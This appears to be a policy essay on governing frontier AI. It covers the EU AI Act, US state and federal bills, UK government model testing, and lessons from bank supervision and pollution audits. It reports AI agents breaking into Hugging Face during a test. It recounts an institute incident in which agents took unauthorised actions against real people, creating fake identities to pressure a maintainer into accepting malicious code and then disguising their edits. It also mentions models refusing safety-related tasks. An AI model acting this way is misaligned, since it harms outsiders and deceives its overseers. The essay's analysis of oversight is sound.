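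The two think tanks disagree less than it seems, because a voluntary pact and a law can support each other, as the institute and the NRC did. Three days after the signing, the Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) took roughly this position, arguing that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it. Much therefore depends on whether the accord leads to a law or replaces one. Duball calls the accord a stopgap, but also reports that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that the Speaker of the House called consensus on it "elusive". Congress has not warned the six AI companies that it will step in if they fail, whereas nuclear executives policed their industry under an increasingly strict NRC and knew that it would.

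## AI laws in the European Union and the United States

Several legislatures have gone beyond voluntary pacts and passed laws on AI. Binding rules for frontier developers already apply in the European Union and California, and will take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. The US Congress has passed no comparable law.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission designed its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act around systems with a single purpose, such as recognising faces or screening job applicants. The draft banned a few uses, imposed heavy duties on "high-risk" ones and left most others alone. ChatGPT did not fit this scheme because its uses are too varied to classify as one, ranging from writing poems to writing computer code. Legislators scrambled to add rules for such models to the already advanced draft, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington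 think tank CSIS.

The added rules cover "general-purpose AI models". Every provider must document its models and publish a summary of the training data, and providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission's guidance names four such risks: biological attacks, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation (The Next Web, *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*). Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, says France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken the requirements because they worried about competitiveness.

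| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| December 2023 | Parliament and governments agree on a text that includes general-purpose models | 32 |
| May 2024 | Governments give final approval | 37 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 51 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
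| December 2027 | Most high-risk duties begin | 79 |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI built into regulated products | 87 |

Legislators took only about a year after ChatGPT's release to agree on rules for a technology that the law's drafters had not foreseen. It then took more than two and a half years to put those rules fully into force. Companies needed some of that time to prepare, and officials needed it to write guidance, but for the last 12 months companies had duties that nobody could enforce. At METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, AI's time horizon grows about 500-fold in 63 months.

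The Act's high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 and August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, largely because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. The Digital Omnibus, the amendment that postponed the duties, took effect on 27 July 2026, about eight months after the proposal and six days before the first deadline. It also banned apps that make fake nude images of people.

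### Who enforces the Act

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, examine models, order corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the European market, but it must follow a formal procedure, and the order would not cover a model running inside a laboratory in California.

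The AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, a Commission official told Soares (2026) for *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The FAA had more people than either team just to oversee Boeing's representatives. The Commission had asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident.

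The Act also provides for a panel of independent scientists who can alert the Commission to dangerous models. Parekh reports that the Commission appointed the panel's 60 members only in June 2026, nearly two years after the Act entered into force.

Until August, EU officials who wanted to examine a model had to rely on the developer's goodwill. They struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, The Next Web reports. A Commission spokesperson said that the Commission's new powers would secure access to Mythos if needed, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But using those powers could provoke US retaliation. After the Commission fined Google under a different law in July, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, The Next Web reports.

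### Why the Hugging Face break-in largely escaped the Act

Twelve days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Even with those powers, the Commission's case would have been uncertain, because the Act does not cover research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, which undercuts one rationale for this exemption, that a model can do little harm before customers use it.

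A minority of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had already released, so a lawyer could argue that the Act covered part of the attack. Parekh says the incident falls into a grey zone. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

Academics may have less protection than a company that tests in private. Many researchers publish their models alongside their papers, often on Hugging Face. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act's drafters did not account for this practice, so those researchers may be liable despite the exemption for science.

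### From a veto to three state laws

California first tried to pass a much stronger law than the one it eventually adopted. The legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down, to hire outside auditors and to withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state could have sued developers for violations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

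Newsom signed the successor, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. New York's RAISE Act lost its strongest parts through amendments. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it. By March 2026 they had brought it close to California's law, in what IAPP calls a "Sacramento Effect", and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million.

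Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the other two laws. It is the first American law to require outside audits of frontier developers. All three laws apply mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the accounting firm KPMG, which compared the laws, their core requirement is that large developers write, carry out and publish a safety framework.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
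|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Report within 72 hours | Report to the state |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Enforcement close to the other two |

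The similarity is deliberate. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the definitions, duties and enforcement mechanisms are nearly identical, and that OpenAI wants them to become the basis of a national standard. OpenAI may prefer one national set of rules to fifty state ones, but its support also fits a pattern CSIS describes, in which the strongest state bills failed and those that mirrored existing industry practice passed.

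None of the three laws lets a state block a release. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, in which companies disclose the risks and investors judge for themselves. In the feedback loop, the states have made developers share more of what they observe but have left the decisions to the developers. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

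The six signatories of the September accord have agreed to engage auditors by a date about a year before the Illinois audits begin. Unlike the accord, Illinois law allows the state to penalise a company that refuses.

### Why Congress has passed no equivalent

In Washington, the debate over AI safety became tied to preemption, the question of whether a federal law should override state ones. The White House wants a light federal standard to replace the states' rules. *Patchwork or Consensus* (Hayden, 2026) reports that Congress twice rejected attempts to override them. In December 2025 Trump instead issued an executive order that could cause states to lose federal money. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, states including Colorado, Utah and Texas dropped or narrowed AI legislation, but California, New York and Illinois continued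 with theirs.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined federal safety rules with preemption of state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but harmful overall because it would override so many state laws. Someone who wants strong rules can reasonably oppose such a bill, since a weak federal law that stops states from acting could be worse than no federal law.

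By September, members of Congress had proposed many AI bills, but none had majority support. One senator wanted to require a kill switch and another wanted to ban superintelligence, but no vote was scheduled on either proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Another Senate draft would have let the government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the deadlock partly to Trump, who still opposed regulation.

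Developers have been drafting legislation too. In October, a bill leaked that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the leading House proposal and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent. Six weeks later, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly asked for a law that would let the government block releases. Anthropic may have changed its mind, but legislators cannot tell which position it will lobby for until it publishes a new draft.

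### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals

Three serious proposals were under discussion by 4 December 2026, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
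|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main approach | No binding federal safety standards | Approval required before any advanced model's release | Safety standards set by the government |

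The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act. Three members from each party introduced it on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In that version, a developer that defied an emergency order faced a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. The developer could demand a fast hearing at which the government would have to justify the order, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The July bill also barred states from imposing new duties concerning catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Trahan's revision no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte, who co-led the original, has not formally joined the revised bill. The bill may have lost Republican support because it dropped preemption.

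The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of the three. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, which would cover a case like Hugging Face's. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect allow the centre to ban fully automated AI research. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs's office described the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

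Its main weakness is that most of its measures would not start until 18 months after it passed. At the doubling times METR has measured, AI's time horizon would grow between 6-fold and about 70-fold in that time. However, the government would gain the power to issue emergency orders almost immediately.

None of these proposals is likely to become law in its present form. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Hashim and colleagues say Democrats will control the next Congress, but Trump could veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

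### Evidence on compliance

Most of the evidence so far concerns whether companies have signed or published documents. Companies can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they meet their duties for general-purpose models. Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, that X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and that Meta has not signed. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it will have to show compliance another way. OpenAI publishes summaries of its training data and cites the article of the Act that requires them.

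Checking that a company follows its safety framework is much harder than checking that the framework exists, which anyone can do. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework called for. OpenAI denied this, and the dispute depended on how to interpret the framework. Companies have an advantage in such disputes because they write the frameworks they must follow.

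A developer can also rewrite its own framework. California requires it to publish any important change within 30 days and give its reasons, but does not require the new version to be as strict as the old one. In February, the law therefore did not stop Anthropic from loosening its commitments to delay. The Illinois audits will be the first compulsory outside check in the United States on whether developers follow their frameworks, and no results will be available before 2028.

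### Whether legislatures have been too slow

The history of these laws supports the pessimists in one important respect, because opponents could stop, weaken or delay a rule by winning at any one stage of a long process. California lost the power to keep unsafe models off the market to a veto, New York lost it to an amendment, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules days before they would have applied. Chatham House expects that a lasting system of international governance may emerge only in response to a crisis, when inaction is clearly more harmful than cooperation.

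The record looks better, though, when measured from the release of ChatGPT. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began 32 months later, and California's law took effect after 37 months. Congress took 21 months after the second 737 MAX crash to reform aircraft certification, a field it had regulated for decades. European and Californian legislators acted without a comparable AI disaster, which counts against the premise that institutions learn only from disasters. Legislators have also revised AI laws faster than they wrote them. New York's amendment took less than three months from introduction to signature.

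Legislatures can require disclosure within about three years and correct the details of those rules within one year. They have had much less success giving anyone the power to stop a dangerous model. Only the EU has done so, and its power does not clearly cover models that companies are still testing.

Some critics think legislatures are moving too fast. *AI Policy Contagion*, from the free-market think tank R Street, counts more than 1,500 state bills related to AI and argues that panic is spreading the worst ideas from state to state. It predicts more "buyer's remorse" as unintended consequences appear. Colorado may be an example. It passed a broad AI law in 2024 and later narrowed it, although federal pressure played a part in the change.

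In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) use "regulatory debt" for the problems that build up when a government relies on laws written for other purposes. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Officials lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. The government had acted fast, but without a public standard that other developers could follow or a court could easily review. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency whose rules would also cover competition and data protection.

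The AI Act suffered from haste and delay. Its drafters designed it for the AI of 2021, then added rules for general-purpose models in about a year, and the standards for its original high-risk rules were still not ready in 2026. Waiting longer would not have solved these problems, because the technology would have changed again. The SAFE AI Act's timetable is a sensible compromise, since a temporary emergency order is easier to undo than a badly written permanent rule. However, 18 months is a long time to rely on emergency orders alone.

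## Government testing of AI in Britain and the United States

An emergency order against a dangerous model is useful only if someone in government can tell that the model is dangerous. Hardly anyone in any government could do this in early 2023. The UK AI Security Institute, which Britain built without passing a law, is the best evidence that a state can acquire this skill quickly.

### How Britain hired its testers

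In April 2023 the British government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI, and in June it put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge. Hogarth later wrote that the responsible ministry had employed only one full-time researcher with frontier AI experience. By November, when the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, it had recruited people from leading AI companies and universities. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and told it to focus on crime and national security instead of subjects such as bias.

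The institute advertised senior research jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, roughly half as a special allowance on top of a civil-service salary. That is a lot for a British official but a fraction of what a frontier developer pays. The institute could also offer early access to unreleased models, time on a national supercomputer and the attention of ministers. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

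Britain's AI Security Institute relies on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. Several developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let governments test models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading ones had not yet done so. Access has improved since then. The institute describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations", and it has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. Developers also let it switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, so that it can measure what a model is able to do, including tasks that are blocked in the public version.

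### The Zero Energy test

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute also spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, which imitates a company that produces sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier networks, Zero Energy had no weakness planted by the testers for models to find, so a model could get in only by a route its builders had not intended.

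The AI Security Institute reported on 1 December 2026 that two OpenAI models got in every time they completed a run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*). The times and costs are from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
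| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in twelve attempts is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, but the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be luck. The models also tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen before in its simulated networks.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The result therefore does not show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company's network. But safeguards can fail, and the institute took only six hours to get around those of an earlier OpenAI model. Even if only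 one attempt in a hundred succeeded against properly defended companies, each break-in would cost an attacker about $17,000 at the median price per attempt.

Safeguards on a closed model matter less once anyone can download an equally capable open model and remove its safeguards. The AI Security Institute has found that two leading open models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, an open equivalent would appear between about March and June 2027. The next open models may lag further behind because the GPT-6 generation was a large advance, but defenders should probably plan for a lag of months rather than years.

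The official warning was timely relative to that deadline. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and published its result 18 days later. The NCSC's own warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), told organisations to reassess their defences. OpenAI had already given the model its "critical" rating for hacking, but the public now also had an assessment from outside the company.

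Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said that nobody had expected a model to solve Zero Energy until 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The institute calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". A test that every run passes cannot show how much more a model could do, so the institute now needs a harder one. The last one took five months to make, and METR's experience suggests that AI is not yet much help in designing such tests.

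### When the institute's own test went wrong

In July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face break-in, agents that the AI Security Institute was testing also took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. The institute had set seven models a hacking challenge and run it 122 times, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. The unauthorised actions occurred in 10 of those runs.

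Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of those actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. About one in five of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included at least one such action, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs. These rates are rough because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

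In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers and created several fake identities to pressure one of them into approving the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. It acknowledged that in several cases the attempts failed only because people were vigilant.

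On the morning of 28 July, security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped every run within an hour. That was much faster than OpenAI, which had taken 54 days to stop its tests after its first warning. But the institute's agents had been misbehaving since 25 July, and nobody had been watching them as they worked.

The institute then scanned the transcripts of all the runs with software and had experts read them. It notified GitHub, which hosted the project, and contacted others affected. It also arranged for METR to review the incident and began auditing its own past tests for similar behaviour it might have missed.

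The institute's account covers its own mistakes as well as the agents' behaviour. Some of the instructions wrongly led agents to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, though agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed. Nobody had told them not to deceive outsiders. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and wrote that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". OpenAI, by contrast, kept its staff's decisions outside the scope of the investigation it allowed.

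It was unclear at first whether the agents thought the people they were attacking were part of a simulation. In October the institute reported that it had replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person. This did not lower the rate of attacks. A better-worded instruction might therefore not have prevented the incident, and the institute is now adding controls on internet access and monitors that can block an agent while it is running.

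The episode is a good example of a public body correcting itself. But the institute's expertise did not protect it from the pacing problem, because staff whose job was to measure the models' growing abilities were still using precautions designed for weaker models.

### The American centre

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in the same week as Britain, in November 2023. It belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency in the Commerce Department. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, less than a tenth of what the British taskforce had started with. It still attracted well-known researchers, including Paul Christiano, who led its work on AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with it in August 2024, and that autumn it tested models jointly with the British institute.

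The US AI Safety Institute grew out of an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left a couple of weeks later and then joined Anthropic. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He kept its voluntary testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but also directed it to assess foreign AI systems and defend American companies against foreign regulation he considered burdensome. That autumn it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

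The British institute also changed its name and priorities, but it continued its main work through a change of governing party and two changes of prime minister. This continuity is valuable because testers improve by comparing each model with the last and by earning the trust of the companies that supply the models. In early 2025, American developers could not be sure that their government's testers would still be in place in six months.

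In December 2026 the American centre still had no general power to demand a model or stop its release. The SAFE AI Act would give this voluntary testing service the powers of a regulator. The centre would then need far more expertise than it started with, and Congress would have to protect the centre's budget and staff from the next change of president.

### Using AI to speed up government

If AI speeds up everyone else, governments might keep pace by using it themselves. Vaintrob (2025) makes this argument in *The AI Adoption Gap*, written for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Financial regulators could scan markets for early signs of manipulation, NIST could test new models faster, and legislators could use AI to find compromises or spot contradictory rules. Vaintrob argues that governments may need more than ordinary competence when problems arrive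 faster and are harder to understand.

The American government was adopting AI slowly when Vaintrob wrote in April 2025. Job adverts from private employers were four times as likely to involve AI as those from public employers, and the gap was widening. Public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did. The Defense Department accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, which left little for the civilian agencies that would oversee most of the economy. But those agencies had more than doubled the number of AI uses they disclosed between 2023 and 2024.

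Vaintrob attributes government agencies' slow adoption of AI to a shortage of technical staff, old computer systems, scattered data and slow purchasing rules. Officials who try a new tool also gain little if it works and may be blamed if it fails. Even a constant delay leaves an agency far behind when AI improves exponentially. At METR's fastest rate, an agency one year behind would be using models with about a seventeenth of the best available time horizon.

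Many of Vaintrob's remedies would make adoption both faster and safer. Agencies could rely on each other's approvals of AI products instead of repeating them. They could also pay technical staff more and hire them faster, organise their data, and build closed environments for testing AI agents. Vaintrob also wants plans for two bad outcomes. If the government became too weak to do its job, outside organisations would need to take over some of its functions. If it ignored AI until a crisis and then rushed to adopt it, teams of experts ready to join agencies at short notice could help it avoid the worst mistakes.

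Adoption sped up soon afterwards. Two days after Vaintrob's paper appeared, the White House told agencies to remove barriers to using AI. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies at $1 for a year. In Britain, the October 2026 budget included £100 million for a biosecurity laboratory that will use AI. The AI Security Institute also used AI to scan its own transcripts after the July incident, a small example of AI helping an overseer. But buying licences and funding laboratories doesn't show that a government is making decisions faster.

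AI can speed up only part of the work of making rules. Suppose a new rule takes 24 months, with 6 spent on research and drafting and 18 on consultation, negotiation and waiting for votes. If AI made the research and drafting ten times faster, the rule would still take 18.6 months. The time saved would be useful, because a quantity that doubles every seven months would grow about 6-fold in 18.6 months, compared with 11-fold in 24. But legislators would have to change how they consult and vote to save much more time, and part of the 18 months exists so that people affected by a rule can object to it.

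The $1 offers also show the danger of a government depending on companies it is supposed to oversee. An agency that has built its work around one company's model will find it expensive to leave when the price rises, and may hesitate to restrict that company. Vaintrob warns that suppliers could use their position to evade oversight or influence policy, and that officials could unknowingly rely on systems that someone has shaped to favour a particular agenda. In 2025 the White House told agencies to avoid getting locked in to one supplier, but only a few companies make the most capable models.

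The models may also do the overseer's work badly. The British institute has tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. It found no confirmed sabotage, but two Anthropic models frequently refused to help with safety-related tasks, though open refusals are at least easy to notice. Agencies could reduce the risk by giving the same work to models from rival companies and checking a sample by hand, but this would require the technical staff that Vaintrob says they lack.

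### What a government can do with a bad result

If the British institute had decided on 13 November that GPT-6.2 Astra was too dangerous to release, it could have told OpenAI, warned ministers and the NCSC, and published its findings. It could not have stopped the release, which came within about a week. On 18 November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's work in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), but noted that it is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, or action when the institute and the company disagree about a model's safety.

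The committee listed ten gaps in British policy. Among other things, the government cannot compel a developer to provide a model, report an incident or halt a deployment, and it has not defined what level of risk is acceptable. Even if the other gaps were filled, officials would still need that definition to decide when to act on a test result.

Giving the institute those powers could make its work harder, because developers might share less with a body that could fine them. They hand over unreleased models with the safeguards off partly because a bad result cannot block a launch. The United States eases a similar problem in aviation by keeping the fact-finding of NASA and the NTSB separate from the FAA's power to ground aircraft. Britain could likewise leave the institute as a research body and give a regulator the power to demand models and act on the institute's findings. That regulator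 would then need a duty to respond to serious warnings, or it could ignore the institute's reports.

A British regulator would still have limited reach. Most of the strongest models come from companies based in the United States and China, so Britain could keep a model off its market but could not stop a company from training or using it in California. The American government has that reach, as it showed in June with its improvised use of export controls against Anthropic. The EU has clearer legal powers but only a small safety team to use them. No government yet combines Britain's testing experience with a legal power to act and authority over the most important companies.

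The institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November. It warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The next day, the government published the letter and Burnham told MPs that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants the G20 countries to reach an agreement in 2027, when Britain holds the group's presidency.

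Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election. More than two years later, the government was still struggling to agree on how far such rules should go, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). Britain had recruited a capable team of testers in about six months because that took money and a few determined people. But to give anyone the authority to act on the test results, ministers must decide which risks they would stop a company from taking, and they have not done so.

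## Outside inspectors in banks, factories and AI companies

Britain's AI testers can find out that a model is dangerous but cannot make its developer act. Bank examiners can find problems at a bank and also make it act on them. Amodei cited bank examiners as a precedent in September 2026, when he committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. But access is only one source of bank examiners' influence, and bank supervision has sometimes failed badly.

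### How examiners supervise a bank

Government examiners work year-round in the offices of the largest American banks. They read internal reports, question staff and check whether the bank's estimates of its own risks make sense. Obstructing them is a federal crime. Their agencies pay them from compulsory fees or other income of their own, so a bank cannot stop paying an examiner it dislikes.

When examiners find a problem, they start with a mild response and can move to harsher ones.

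| Step | What happens | Does the public know? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory letter | Examiners list problems and tell the bank to fix them | No |
| Lower rating | The bank may lose permission to expand | No |
| Memorandum of understanding | The bank signs a promise to correct the problems | Usually not |
| Formal order | The agency imposes duties or limits that it can enforce in law | Usually |
| Fines and dismissals | The agency penalises the bank or bars its managers | Usually |
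| Closure | The authorities revoke the bank's licence and take it over | Yes |

Rosenbacke and colleagues say that supervisors use the lower enforcement steps a thousand times for each time they use the top one. A letter works because the bank knows the supervisor could take stronger action.

There is fairly good evidence that supervision makes banks safer. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser compared banks of similar size that got different amounts of attention from the Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank. The Fed gives extra attention to the largest banks in each of its districts, so a bank near the top in one district may get more than a bank of the same size that ranks much lower in another. The banks that got more attention held safer loans, but did not grow more slowly or earn less.

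The result of an inspection can also depend on who does it. State and federal examiners take turns inspecting many smaller American banks on a fixed schedule. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) that federal examiners downgraded these banks about twice as often as state examiners did.

Compulsory fees do not guarantee a supervisor's independence if a bank can choose its supervisor by changing its type of licence. Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, provided 12–15% of the revenue of its main regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. Senate investigators found that the office had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank in the five years before it collapsed in 2008, but had not forced it to correct them. Congress later abolished the office.

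### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

Silicon Valley Bank roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as technology companies deposited their cash. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Nearly all its deposits exceeded the government insurance limit, so its customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

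The Fed's examiners identified many of the bank's problems before it failed, according to the *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). In late 2021 they sent the bank six findings about its ability to meet withdrawals, and in May 2022 they sent three about its board, risk management and internal audit. That summer they lowered its management rating, and in November they criticised how it handled interest-rate risk. They were still preparing a memorandum of understanding when the bank failed on 10 March 2023. By then it had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

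Customers had withdrawn more than $40 billion the day before and had asked for another $100 billion that morning. The bank was not prepared for this, even after sixteen months of letters from its supervisors. Rules that tie a supervisor's response to a bank's capital did not help either, because the bank's reported capital looked healthy until the end.

The Fed's reviewers blamed the bank's managers first, but they also faulted the Fed's own supervisors, who had underestimated the bank's problems as it grew and had not made it fix the ones they found. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. It is reasonable to require evidence from supervisors, because their decisions can damage a business, but here collecting it used up the time in which they could have acted. In late 2025, however, the Fed's new head of supervision planned to cut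 its supervisory staff by about 30%.

Credit Suisse collapsed nine days after Silicon Valley Bank, when the Swiss government arranged its sale to a rival, UBS. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, had inspected the bank on site 108 times between 2018 and 2022. It reported in *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023) that these inspections found 382 points requiring action, 113 of them high or critical risks. FINMA had also reprimanded the bank, opened formal proceedings and demanded more cash reserves, but Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that it never used its strongest power.

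FINMA concluded that it needed more powers, including the right to fine banks and clearer rules for holding individual managers responsible. It was reviewing its own failure, so it had an interest in reaching that conclusion. A parliamentary inquiry in 2024 also mainly blamed the bank's management, but it criticised FINMA for relaxing the bank's capital requirements.

In both cases the examiners recognized that something was wrong but did not decide in time what to do about it. Secrecy made the delay easier, because depositors and shareholders could not read the findings and so put no pressure on managers to fix the problems. Bank supervisors keep findings secret partly because publishing them could start a run. Publishing a critical report on an AI model carries no comparable danger, although it might help attackers or competitors.

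### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Banks differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of who chooses and pays the inspector. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested that effect directly in Gujarat, India, for *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state's pollution board. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation might lose the client. Factories could also often buy an audit for less than it would have cost to measure their emissions honestly.

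The researchers worked with the board on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. For the others, the researchers changed several things together:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned to some factories, without warning the auditor, and repeated the measurements.
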